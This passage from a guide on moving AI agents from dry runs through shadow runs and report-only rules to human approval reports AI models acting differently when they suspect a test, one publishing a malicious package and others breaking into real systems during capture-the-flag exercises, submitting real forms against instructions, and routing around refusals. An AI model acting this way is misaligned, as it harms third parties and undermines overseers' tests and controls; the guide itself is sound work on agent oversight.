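Reading the agent's instructions takes less effort than any dry run but predicts even less about what the agent will do. In Taneja and Weber's other experiment, 50 commands, or 34.7% of those the agent ran, were of undocumented types, and they were concentrated in 14 of the 39 skills. The share had been 36.6% in an earlier run, so it changed little between runs, unlike the count of forbidden actions.

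### The agent may take the rehearsal for a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour and that its absence increased it. An agent may therefore complete its dry runs without a violation partly because it recognises them as dry runs.

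Conversely, believing that nothing is real can make an agent more reckless. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 considered publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The model wrote in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the websites' identities and took the computers' date, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. It published the package on what was in fact the real internet.

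This was one run, and as with the PocketOS agent, the model's own explanation may not give the real cause. Still, if an agent behaves differently when it thinks the effects aren't real, a dry run could make it look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on the task. An agent that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave unusually well. An agent asked to attack something may do things in an exercise that it would refuse to do elsewhere. Obviously fake volume names could make the volume agent more careful or less careful, and nobody can tell which from the rehearsal alone.

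Withholding an action's effect at the enforcement point makes a dry run slightly harder for the agent to detect, because the prompt doesn't have to mention it. The agent may still notice that its deletions never take effect. Letting it work on a private copy hides this better, and shadow runs on real requests remove the need to invent a test scenario. Neither guarantees that the agent will behave the same once its permissions change.

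### When the rehearsal isn't isolated

The PyPI upload was one of three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside company, provided the environment. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the internet.

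In one exercise, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke in. In four runs it extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, the malicious package was on PyPI for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the remaining exercise, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application before it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

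The prompt described the test environment as isolated, but its network was not. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this until Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-out from one of its test environments. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs as the exercises ran, would have exposed the fault sooner.

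Anthropic's first search was also incomplete, because it missed a set of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, adds a fourth incident, from January, in an environment built by the same partner. Exercises had therefore been reaching real systems unnoticed for about six months before the July review. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. These are the company's own findings. It has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation lasting an initial eight weeks.

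A team rehearsing the volume agent can test the sandbox's isolation by running a program inside it that tries a harmless call to the production account, such as listing its volumes. The rehearsal starts only if the call fails. The sandbox should also contain no credential that works in production, so that a stray token like the one at PocketOS can't cause a real deletion during a rehearsal. EffectMatch applies a similar precaution to databases. Before running an action, it checks for routes by which a change could go unobserved, and it doesn't start if it finds one that it can neither monitor nor block.

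Some rehearsals have no barrier, only an instruction to stop before the last step. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives two examples. A research model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. Such an instruction works only if the agent knows which click is the last one. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

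## Observation: running on real requests while effects or rules are held back

The observation stage covers two arrangements with opposite risks. A shadow run records the agent's actions without carrying them out. A report-only rule lets the actions take effect and logs the ones it would have refused.

Suppose the nightly scheduler calls the volume-deleting agent in production, and the agent issues delete calls for three volumes. The third has no snapshot and holds the only copy of a customer's records. The team has just written a rule against deleting any volume without a snapshot.

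| | Shadow run | Report-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the enforcement point does | Records the three calls and forwards none | Forwards all three calls and notes that the rule would have refused the third |
| The next morning | All three volumes still exist | All three are gone, including the customer's records |
| What the log helps to judge | The agent | The rule |

A report-only rule adds no danger if the agent already had permission to delete volumes unattended, because the third volume would have been deleted that night anyway. Such a rule is a sensible way to test a tighter limit on something already live. But it is misleading to describe a new agent as "under observation" when it is behind report-only rules alone, because that agent is at the live stage. A permission table should therefore record either "shadow run" or "live, with this rule reporting only".

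Labels in published systems don't reliably indicate which arrangement is in use. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes a common record for agents' actions on different platforms. It uses "observe_only" where the evidence arrives after the action has run or the agent has given up, so nobody can count on stopping the action.

### How a shadow run works

For the volume agent, a shadow run could go like this:

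1. The scheduler's request goes to the engineer who does the clean-up now, and software sends a copy to the agent.
2. The agent reads the real production inventory. Its delete calls stop at the enforcement point, which stores each one with the time, the volume's identifier and the provider's records at that moment.
3. The engineer does her own clean-up without seeing the agent's list.
4. Software pairs the two lists and finds the volumes on which they differ.
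5. A second engineer looks into each difference and records the cause.

The causes in step 5 need separate labels. The agent may have been wrong, or the engineer may have been. The two may have reached the same decision by different routes, for example if the agent wanted to take a snapshot first. Or they may have seen different facts, for example if somebody attached the volume in the hour between their checks.

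Medicine probably has the most experience with this method, under the name of silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, see a major gap in local evidence of how medical AI performs, and list "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation" among the method's other names. Kwong and colleagues, in *The silent trial* (2022), show why local evidence matters. Their model for predicting which infants had a blocked kidney had achieved an AUC of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance of ranking a random affected infant above a random unaffected one. On new patients in the silent trial, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers traced the fall to changes in the patients' ages, which kidney was blocked and the format of the images. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. Clinicians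 never saw the predictions during the trial, so the bad ones couldn't influence treatment.

The volume agent could fail in a similar way if it had run only in the test account. Production volumes may be older, have different labels or belong to servers that run once a month.

Hiding the agent's list in step 3 also follows medical practice. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial that hid the system's outputs from radiologists, which ruled out automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. An engineer who has already read the agent's list is likely to agree with it more often, so her agreement is weaker evidence.

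### Agreement with people is an imperfect measure

Suppose the production account has 400 volumes. The engineer deletes 20 and keeps 380. The agent also proposes 20 deletions, but two of them are volumes she kept, and it misses two that she deleted. They agree on 396 of the 400 volumes, or 99%, but an agent that never proposed anything would agree with her on 95%. A team should count the two kinds of error separately, because the two volumes the agent missed add a little to the storage bill, while the two it wrongly selected could hold customer records.

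*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) warns against assuming that a reviewer's correction is right, since reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed. The engineer and the agent can also make the same mistake. If both rely on the provider's ninety-day attachment record, they will both select an archive that the auditors open once a year.

Clinical researchers have often relied on convenient measures. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Tikhomirov and colleagues, included 75 of the 891 articles it identified from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical scores such as AUC. Far fewer described checking the model's outputs against the clinical facts on site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials in healthcare. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global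 guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov called the lack of guidance concerning because AI models can be unpredictable in real settings without thorough testing.

A shadow run allows a better check on deletions, because the agent doesn't actually delete the volume. If the engineer doesn't delete it either, software can monitor whether any server attaches it over the next ninety days. *AI as an intervention* recommends something similar for silent trials in medicine, measuring an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters. A later attachment is strong evidence that deleting the volume would have been a mistake. If no server attaches it, that is weaker evidence that deletion was safe, as the auditors' archive shows. The engineer could also postpone her own deletions for ninety days, so that the check covers the volumes she and the agent both chose to delete.

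### Multi-step work drifts from reality

Shadow runs suit single-step decisions. Longer jobs have the same problem in a shadow run as in a dry run, because later steps depend on results that never happened. People also keep changing the real account during a shadow run.

Suppose the agent plans to take a snapshot of a volume, check the snapshot, delete the volume and notify its owner. The enforcement point withholds the snapshot request, so the agent has nothing to check. Meanwhile, the engineer deletes the volume herself, and the agent's next call refers to a volume that no longer exists. From then on, the log records neither what the agent would have done in practice nor a sensible response to the account's actual state.

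A team can limit the drift between the agent's run and the engineer's by restarting the agent before every step. Software shows the agent what the engineer has done so far, records only its next action and compares that action with hers. This makes each comparison fair, but because every step starts from the engineer's work, the team can't see how the agent's mistakes would accumulate. If the agent matches her on 97% of steps and its errors are independent, it would match her on every step of a ten-step job only about 74% of the time (0.97<sup>10</sup>).

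If nobody deletes the three volumes the agent selected on Monday, it will probably select them again on Tuesday. After thirty such nights, the log contains ninety proposals that look correct but concern only three volumes. If the workflow allows three deletions a night, the agent may never propose a fourth volume. The team should count each proposed volume once and hide it from the agent's later listings.

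### Shadow, trial and production in CHAP

CHAP (version 0.2, June 2026) is a draft protocol by Brightbeam AI employees for recording work that people and agents do together. It defines three modes. In shadow mode, software records the agent's output but doesn't deliver it. In trial mode, the software may deliver the output, but a person reviews every result. In production mode, the organisation's policy determines what people review, perhaps a sample plus anything risky or uncertain.

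The definition of trial mode doesn't specify whether review comes before or after delivery. Correcting a draft report the next day may be good enough, but someone has to review a deletion before it happens, and in that case trial mode becomes the approval stage.

CHAP also has fields that help classify disagreements. A reviewer who changes the agent's output can record whether she refined the same decision or replaced it with a different one. Shahid and colleagues point out that these call for different repairs, because the first is a problem with how the agent delivered a correct decision and the second is a problem with its judgement. The protocol also records abstention, where the agent declines to decide, separately from a timeout or a failure. It is useful for a volume agent to decline to judge a volume with an unreadable history, but a log of deletions alone would not show that it had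 done so.

When deciding on promotion, Shahid and colleagues recommend looking at how often the agent agrees with people, its overrides, abstentions and incidents, its speed and cost, and how stable its performance is across shifts, teams and kinds of data. They set no thresholds, arguing that acceptable risk differs between fields. They also recommend looking at which tasks the agent has covered, but their sample promotion check requires only a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents, no policy violations, limits on the other rates and a person's sign-off. A volume agent could pass it with a thousand easy deletions. The sample is only illustrative, and a team that adopts it should add a condition on coverage.

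### Report-only rules

Report-only rules are much older than language-model agents. SELinux, a security system built into Linux, restricts which files and services each program may use. In permissive mode, it logs accesses that its policy forbids but still allows them. An administrator can apply this mode to the whole machine or to only one kind of program. Websites have a similar tool called Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only. A site sends the browser a list of the sources from which a page may load scripts and other material. If the page requests a script from a source that isn't on the list, the browser loads it anyway and sends a report to an address the site has chosen. The site can keep enforcing one list while it tests a stricter one this way.

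The log of a report-only rule also differs from what would happen under enforcement, because it records what a program does after a forbidden action has succeeded. In SELinux's permissive mode, a program may enter a forbidden directory and then open several forbidden files inside it, and SELinux logs those accesses too. Under enforcement, the program would have stopped at the directory. The difference is larger for agents, since an agent may respond to a refusal by trying another route, as one did in Taneja and Weber's experiment. A report-only rule refuses nothing, so the team won't see that response until the rule is enforced.

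Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents, checks tool calls against a set of policies at an enforcement point called a gateway. The platform has two switches with a LOG_ONLY setting, which has a different effect in each. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains both.

The LOG_ONLY setting applies to the whole policy engine. When it is on, the gateway ignores the engine's decisions, so no policy can block anything, even one marked as active. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* advises customers to test their policies this way before enforcing them, to avoid accidentally refusing legitimate calls or disrupting production. That is good advice for an agent that only reads. If the agent can delete volumes, however, LOG_ONLY removes the gateway's protection while nobody yet knows how the agent behaves. In that case, the team could run the test in the test account instead.

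The other switch applies to a single policy while the engine keeps enforcing the rest. The risk depends on whether that policy permits or forbids requests, because the engine allows a request only if an active policy permits it and no active policy forbids it. If a policy forbidding deletions without a snapshot is set to LOG_ONLY, those deletions go ahead wherever another policy permits them. If a policy permitting the scheduler's deletions is set to LOG_ONLY, they are refused until an active policy permits them. Testing a new permission this way can't delete a volume, so it is closer to a shadow run, although the agent does receive a refusal and may change course.

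AWS also counts how often a LOG_ONLY policy would have changed the decision, and treats this count as the main signal for promotion. If the count stays at zero, enforcing the policy won't block current traffic. The count can mislead a team that is testing several policies at once, because the engine compares each one with the active policies and ignores the others being tested.

Suppose the permission for the scheduler and the ban on deleting volumes without snapshots are both on trial, and no active policy allows the deletions. The engine already refuses every deletion, so the count of decisions the ban would change is zero. A team might conclude that the ban is unnecessary and activate only the permission. The next night, the agent could delete the volume with the customer's only records. Activating the ban first is safer.

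### One deployment with rules fixed in advance

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a check moved from reporting to enforcement. Wu runs a system of language-model agents that produces digests and analyses. The system sometimes turned an internal error into fluent but false content, such as an analysis of a "platform crisis" based on captured error pages. With help from Anthropic's Claude, Wu built an observer, a program that applies five fixed rules to the outputs each day. When a rule fires, a language model examines the text, and any problem it reports counts only if it quotes the text exactly.

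The observer began in what Wu calls shadow mode. Its findings appeared in a separate part of a report and neither lowered the system's quality scores nor alerted anyone. Despite the name, this is close to a report-only rule, because Wu held back the observer's verdicts while the agents' outputs still reached the user.

The observer had raised no false alarms on four legitimate texts in an offline test, but its first production run, on 29 June, produced a systematic one. A rule meant to catch repeated filler text fired on star ratings, which about ten sources repeated legitimately. The alarm would have recurred every day, but Wu fixed the problem the same day. The observer then raised no alarms during a registered 26-day window from 30 June to 25 July.

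Before reading the results, Wu wrote down three conditions for enforcement: the observer must have no unfixed, recurring false alarm; it must have made at least one confirmed catch or had a clean window; and it must make almost no calls to the language model on quiet days. The observer met all three, and Wu switched it to enforcement, in which its findings affect the scores and alert a person. Over the next 12 observed days it again raised no alarms. Wu therefore reports its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) as undefined, and had committed beforehand not to present a quiet period as success.

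The 26 days are therefore evidence that the observer is unlikely to raise many false alarms, but not that it detects failures. In offline tests it caught all six failures of kinds that its rules already covered and none of the four new kinds. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had left nothing in the output for any such program to read. Wu acknowledges that one can't tell from the live data whether the observer was silent because the system was healthy or because it missed the faults.

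Wu designed and ran this single system and judged the results, so the study can't provide an error rate for other systems. It does show that one day of real traffic can expose a fault that offline tests missed, and that the switch to enforcement needs testing too. Before turning enforcement on, Wu found that the program that starts the observer never loaded the file containing the setting, so the observer would have stayed in shadow mode. On the day of the change, the findings reached the scoring step too late to count, although the reports described them as affecting the scores. A team that starts enforcing a rule for the volume agent should immediately test it with a harmless request that ought to be refused, such as deleting an empty volume created for the purpose.

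### How observation becomes permanent

Email has a report-only setting that many organisations never leave. DMARC is a public record in which the owner of an internet domain asks mail systems how to treat messages that use the domain's name but fail authentication. The owner can ask them to treat these messages as suspicious ("quarantine"), refuse them ("reject") or take no action ("none"). Owners can start at "none", read the reports that mail systems send back, fix authentication for any legitimate senders that fail, and then move to enforcement.

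Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* found 458,467 domains with a DMARC record in a July 2026 snapshot of the million most popular. Only 46.9% of them enforced it fully, down 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. Some of the others enforce it on part of their mail, so they aren't all at "none". EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) counts domains at "none" directly. In early 2026, they made up 29.2% of the top 1.8 million domains and 56% of those with a valid record. The share is lower among the most popular sites, at 36% of domains with a record in August 2026, according to Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*. EasyDMARC and Chenard's company, Palisade, both work in email authentication and have a commercial interest in the problem, but Berezin's independent count is consistent with their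 findings.

These snapshots don't show how long any one domain has stayed at "none". New domains starting at "none" could lower the enforcing share even while older domains moved to enforcement. The records themselves are better evidence of neglect. Berezin found 58,064 domains with an identical record containing only the version and "none", and another 32,682 with the same text minus the final semicolon. Together they make up about a fifth of domains with a record. Their owners have asked for no action, and they receive no reports because their records give no address to send them to. Chenard similarly found that 20.7% of domains with a record had no address for the summary reports.

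Berezin blames Google and Yahoo's 2024 rules for bulk senders, which required a record but not enforcement. Many owners did only what the rules required. Fear also keeps some owners from enforcing. Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for his family, commented under Berezin's article that he had considered "quarantine" but worried it would worsen his delivery problems, and that he had no time to process the reports.

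A team with a report-only rule for its volume agent has similar incentives. Whoever turns on enforcement is visibly responsible if a legitimate clean-up then fails, while leaving it off has no obvious consequence until a volume disappears. Meanwhile, the rule appears on the team's list of safeguards. An endless shadow run mostly wastes money, but a rule left in report-only mode leaves the original danger in place. Each needs a named person who reads its log and a written condition for ending it.

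### Ending observation by coverage

A condition such as "thirty days without a problem" can be met when very little happens. The production account may have had few unused volumes that month. A 26-day window placed at random includes the end of a quarter only about two times in seven, so it would usually miss a volume that the finance team attaches only for quarterly accounts.

A better condition lists the types of request that the agent will face and requires enough reviewed cases of each. After thirty nights of shadow runs, the volume agent's record might look like this:

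| Type of volume | Different volumes observed | Wrong decisions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattached, with a recent snapshot | 140 | 0 | Ready for approval |
| Unattached, with no snapshot | 11 | 2 | Repair the agent and continue the shadow run |
| Attached to a stopped server | 25 | 0 | Ready for approval |
| Attached only at the end of a quarter | 0 | None to judge | Not covered |

Overall, the agent was right about 174 of 176 volumes, or 98.9%. That figure doesn't show that both mistakes were in the group where a wrong deletion does the most harm, or that one group never appeared. A row with no cases supports no conclusion, and the number of cases each row needs depends on how rare a failure the team wants to rule out.

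Before the table is full, the team can narrow the workflow's definition so that the enforcement point accepts deletions only for volumes with a recent snapshot, and move that narrower job to approval. For the missing types, engineers can replay old requests or create volumes with the right history. If the agent can tell that these are artificial, the result is weaker, for the same reason as in a dry run.

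A report-only rule needs to be tested on both requests it should refuse and requests it should let through. A rule that has logged nothing for a month may suit the traffic, or it may contain a typo that stops it from ever matching. Wu's offline tests check for this by switching off each of the observer's rules in turn and confirming that the old failure it was supposed to catch now gets through. If the failure is still caught, the test hasn't shown that the rule does anything.

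Somebody has to write the list of types, and it will be incomplete. Past incidents and engineers' stories of near misses are good places to start, and any disagreement that fits no existing row should get a new one. Some types may never turn up, so waiting for full coverage could extend the run forever. A calendar date is useful as a deadline for a decision. If no quarter-end volume has appeared by then, the person who owns the log has to choose whether the team will create it, exclude that type from the workflow or extend the run.

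## Approval by a person, and what a yes is evidence of

Suppose the volume agent has done well in its shadow run on volumes with a recent snapshot, and its owners move that job to the approval stage, where an engineer accepts or rejects each deletion. If she rejects a bad deletion, she saves the volume immediately. Some weeks later, the team reviews her answers to decide whether these deletions still need her approval.

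That later use depends on an argument:

1. The engineer understood what each proposed action would do.
2. She judged each one with care.
3. She would have refused a bad one.
4. She approved nearly all of them, so the agent is reliable enough to work without her.

The first three steps are claims about the engineer, and researchers have tested all of them, mostly on people who supervise coding agents.

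### What the prompt shows

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from wiped drives to security flaws that nobody had yet exploited. The user's review was among the causes in 105 reports. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects on the files.

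One of their examples is a prompt to run a Python file called setup.py. It looks like routine installation, but a user who accepts it has authorised whatever code is in the file. A prompt from the volume agent could be just as accurate and just as unhelpful. An engineer who sees "Delete volume" followed by an identifier can't tell from the prompt that the volume is in production, or that the provider will delete its backups too.

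These reports show how a person can read a prompt properly and still not know what she is accepting. People post them when something has gone wrong, so the counts can't show how often prompts mislead people.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those surveyed, 73.0% believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected.

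Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user commits them, so the user can review the changed files instead of the commands. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user to accept or discard them. The volume agent's prompt has to rely on a dry-run forecast instead, which may have gaps.

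### How carefully people look

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people over about seven months of 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests, or proposed code changes, from coding agents. The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late period, and found that the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%.

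| Agent | Repeat reviewers | Early approval rate | Change (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | 28.1% | +9.1 | +5.8 to +12.3 |
| Devin | 95 | 33.0% | +3.8 | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | 35.5% | +1.8 | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | 39.8% | −1.4 | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only Copilot's interval excludes zero, and the intervals overlap, so it would be rash to conclude that one agent lulls people more than another.

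Reviewers also wrote about 22% fewer comments per review as they gained experience. The agents' pull requests weren't getting smaller. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers becoming more lenient in general doesn't explain the rise in approval of the agents' pull requests.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, meaning that people inspect less after a run of good experiences. But they had no measure of code quality, and all four agents received updates during 2025. If the code improved, a higher approval rate was the right response, and some drop in commenting may have been too. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because reviewers had longer queues. A team looking at its own rising approval rate has the same difficulty telling whether the agent has improved or its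 engineers are checking less carefully.

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so an engineer may well give a volume deletion more attention than a routine command.

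Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approve agents' actions without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one type of action. The share was still 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. If that holds elsewhere, the teams most eager to promote an agent will often be relying on the least carefully considered approvals.

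Anthropic has published usage data for Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same study, puts the share above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. It also reports that the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's caution that manual approval is the default, so some of the shift to automatic approval may just be users configuring the product to their preferences.

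The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users still supervise. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, which may be a better use of their attention than answering a prompt for every command. This suits code, which people can usually revert, but not the deletion of a volume, where an engineer who interrupts afterwards is too late. Since nobody judged the automatically approved actions, a team shouldn't count them as approvals by a person.

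### Whether people refuse a bad action

Anthropic also tested refusals directly, as described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

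Anthropic ran the study in support of a product that replaces these prompts, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. An engineer responsible for customer records would probably do better, but even if she caught four times as many dangerous actions as the testers did, she would miss nearly half of them.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond the task, or 40.3%. Some of these were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. But 12 also let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

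Asking for approval less often might help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. It argues from a model, without human subjects, that the second guard can be less safe because routine requests use up the attention needed for the dangerous one. Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5% fits this. A team can cut prompts by, for example, letting the agent do harmless work in a sandbox.

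Yan's results are a reason not to rely on reducing the number of prompts alone. Another group in the study wrote standing rules first and then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them. The comparison is imperfect, because their own rules determined which actions they saw and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment, but these people clearly weren't strict even with fewer prompts.

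How carefully people review a request may depend on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste. Even so, an engineer may think harder about one list of twelve volumes than about a separate prompt for each.

Anthropic's solution is an automated check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw. Because no person approves each action, this is live execution behind a filter and belongs to a different stage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

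### The reviewer is part of the record

Suppose the engineer is much better than Anthropic's testers. The agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 100 are wrong. She approves all 900 correct ones and rejects 90 of the wrong ones. Of the 910 deletions she approves, 10 are wrong, an error rate of about 1.1%.

If the team promotes the agent because of that figure, the next 1,000 deletions will include about 100 wrong ones. The 1.1% measures the agent and the engineer together, and promotion removes the engineer. The errors she had been catching may also be the worst ones, since she is most likely to have caught the obviously disastrous deletions.

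If the engineer caught all 100 errors, we would learn even less about the agent from the deletions she approved, because they would all be correct however bad the agent was.

The table shows the same agent, which is wrong in 10% of its proposals, with different engineers. The 60% and 13.6% are illustrative figures, roughly equal to the refusal rates that Yan and Anthropic measured.

| Share of wrong proposals the engineer catches | Wrong deletions approved, per 1,000 proposals | Error rate among approved deletions | Share of all proposals approved |
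|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% | 91.0% |
| 60% | 40 | 4.3% | 94.0% |
| 13.6% | 86 | 8.8% | 98.6% |
| 0% | 100 | 10.0% | 100% |

The team sees the last column every day, but it learns the error rate among approved deletions only if somebody later discovers the mistakes. A rule such as "promote after 95% approval" would promote this agent under the two careless engineers but keep it at the approval stage under the two more careful ones.

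The 97% approval rate for Claude Code is just as hard to interpret. If reviewers accept every correct action, the agent could be wrong 3% of the time with reviewers catching every error, or wrong 22% of the time with reviewers catching 13.6% of errors.

### A promotion rule based on corrections

Some of this goes away if the team counts the proposals that the engineer rejected or changed, as well as the ones she let through. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a promotion rule along these lines. It applies to each of an agent's skills separately, and it groups the agent's outputs into windows, each a fixed number of consecutive outputs. The correction rate is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. The agent moves up a tier for that skill when it meets these conditions:

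- The correction rate in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The latest rate is at or below a set limit.
- If the team has a validated automatic scorer, enough outputs in the latest window reach the passing score.
- A person authorises the promotion, and the system records the authorisation.

Suppose each window contains 50 proposed deletions and the limit is 3%. The engineer corrects six proposals in the first window, then four, three and one, so the correction rates are 12%, 8%, 6% and 2%. The latest rate is below both the limit and the 12% of three windows earlier, so if there is no scorer, the agent needs only a signature.

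Now suppose the agent never improved and made six mistakes in every window. The engineer caught all six at first, then four, three and one as she got used to accepting. The correction rates are the same as before, so the agent passes again. Requiring improvement makes things worse here, because a reviewer who is losing interest produces the decline that the rule requires. Taken literally, the rule also prevents an agent that needed no corrections from the start from ever being promoted, because its correction rate can't fall below zero.

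Weber and Taneja concede that the main weakness is that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They say that teams must monitor reviewers' engagement, and recommend periodic "seeded checks". But the formula has no term for engagement, so a team could follow it exactly and never check whether reviewers are engaged. Whoever signs the authorisation should therefore ask for the engineer's catch rate as well as the agent's correction rate. Their pilot used a language model to score written answers and didn't test whether the rule promotes the right agents.

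### Measuring the reviewer

A seeded check, or planted case, is a proposal the team knows is wrong and mixes in with the real ones. For the volume agent, the team's software could propose deleting a volume that a server used yesterday. The enforcement point never forwards planted proposals, so nothing happens if the engineer accepts one. Anthropic's experiment worked the same way.

The team can use the result to correct its estimate of the agent's error rate. If the engineer rejects only wrong proposals, that rate is roughly the share of real proposals she rejects, divided by her catch rate. Suppose she rejects 30 of 1,000 real proposals and 24 of 40 planted ones. Her catch rate is 60%, so the agent's error rate is about 3% ÷ 0.6, or 5%. With only 40 planted cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 4% to 7%.

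This works only if the planted cases are about as hard to spot as the agent's real mistakes. Almost any engineer, even an inattentive one, would notice a volume called "customer-records-live", so past rejections and disagreements from the shadow run are better material. The team should tell engineers that planted cases exist, partly because secret tests tend to damage working relationships when colleagues find out about them. Knowing about the cases may also make engineers more careful, and the measured catch rate would then hold only while the planting continues.

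A second engineer can also review a random sample of approved deletions without seeing the first engineer's answers. This finds mistakes that nobody thought to plant, but slowly. In the example with 910 approvals and 10 errors, a sample of 100 would contain about one error on average and would have a 31% chance of containing none. The second engineer has to review each deletion before it runs or while the provider can still reverse it. She also needs information that the first engineer didn't have, such as an answer from the volume's owner, or she may repeat the same mistake.

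Yu and colleagues suggest rechecking long runs of approvals by one person and rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends rotation, along with tracking whether people disagree with the agent less often as they tire.

All of these checks need a log of what the agent first proposed. Such logs seem to be uncommon, as only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported logging or auditing agents' actions. If the agent lists ten volumes and the engineer unticks one before accepting, a log of completed actions shows nine correct deletions but not the mistake. The log should keep the original list, her change and her reason. A reason like "this volume is in use" counts against the agent, but "not during the release tonight" probably doesn't. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that tools distinguish refusing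 one action from ruling out a whole approach. An engineer who never wants the agent to judge volumes by age could then say so once, instead of rejecting each proposal.

### Approving one exact effect

An approval is poor evidence if nobody can tell what it covered. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's automated check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. A team can make the same mistake when reading its own log, by treating approval of one deletion as approval of deletions in general.

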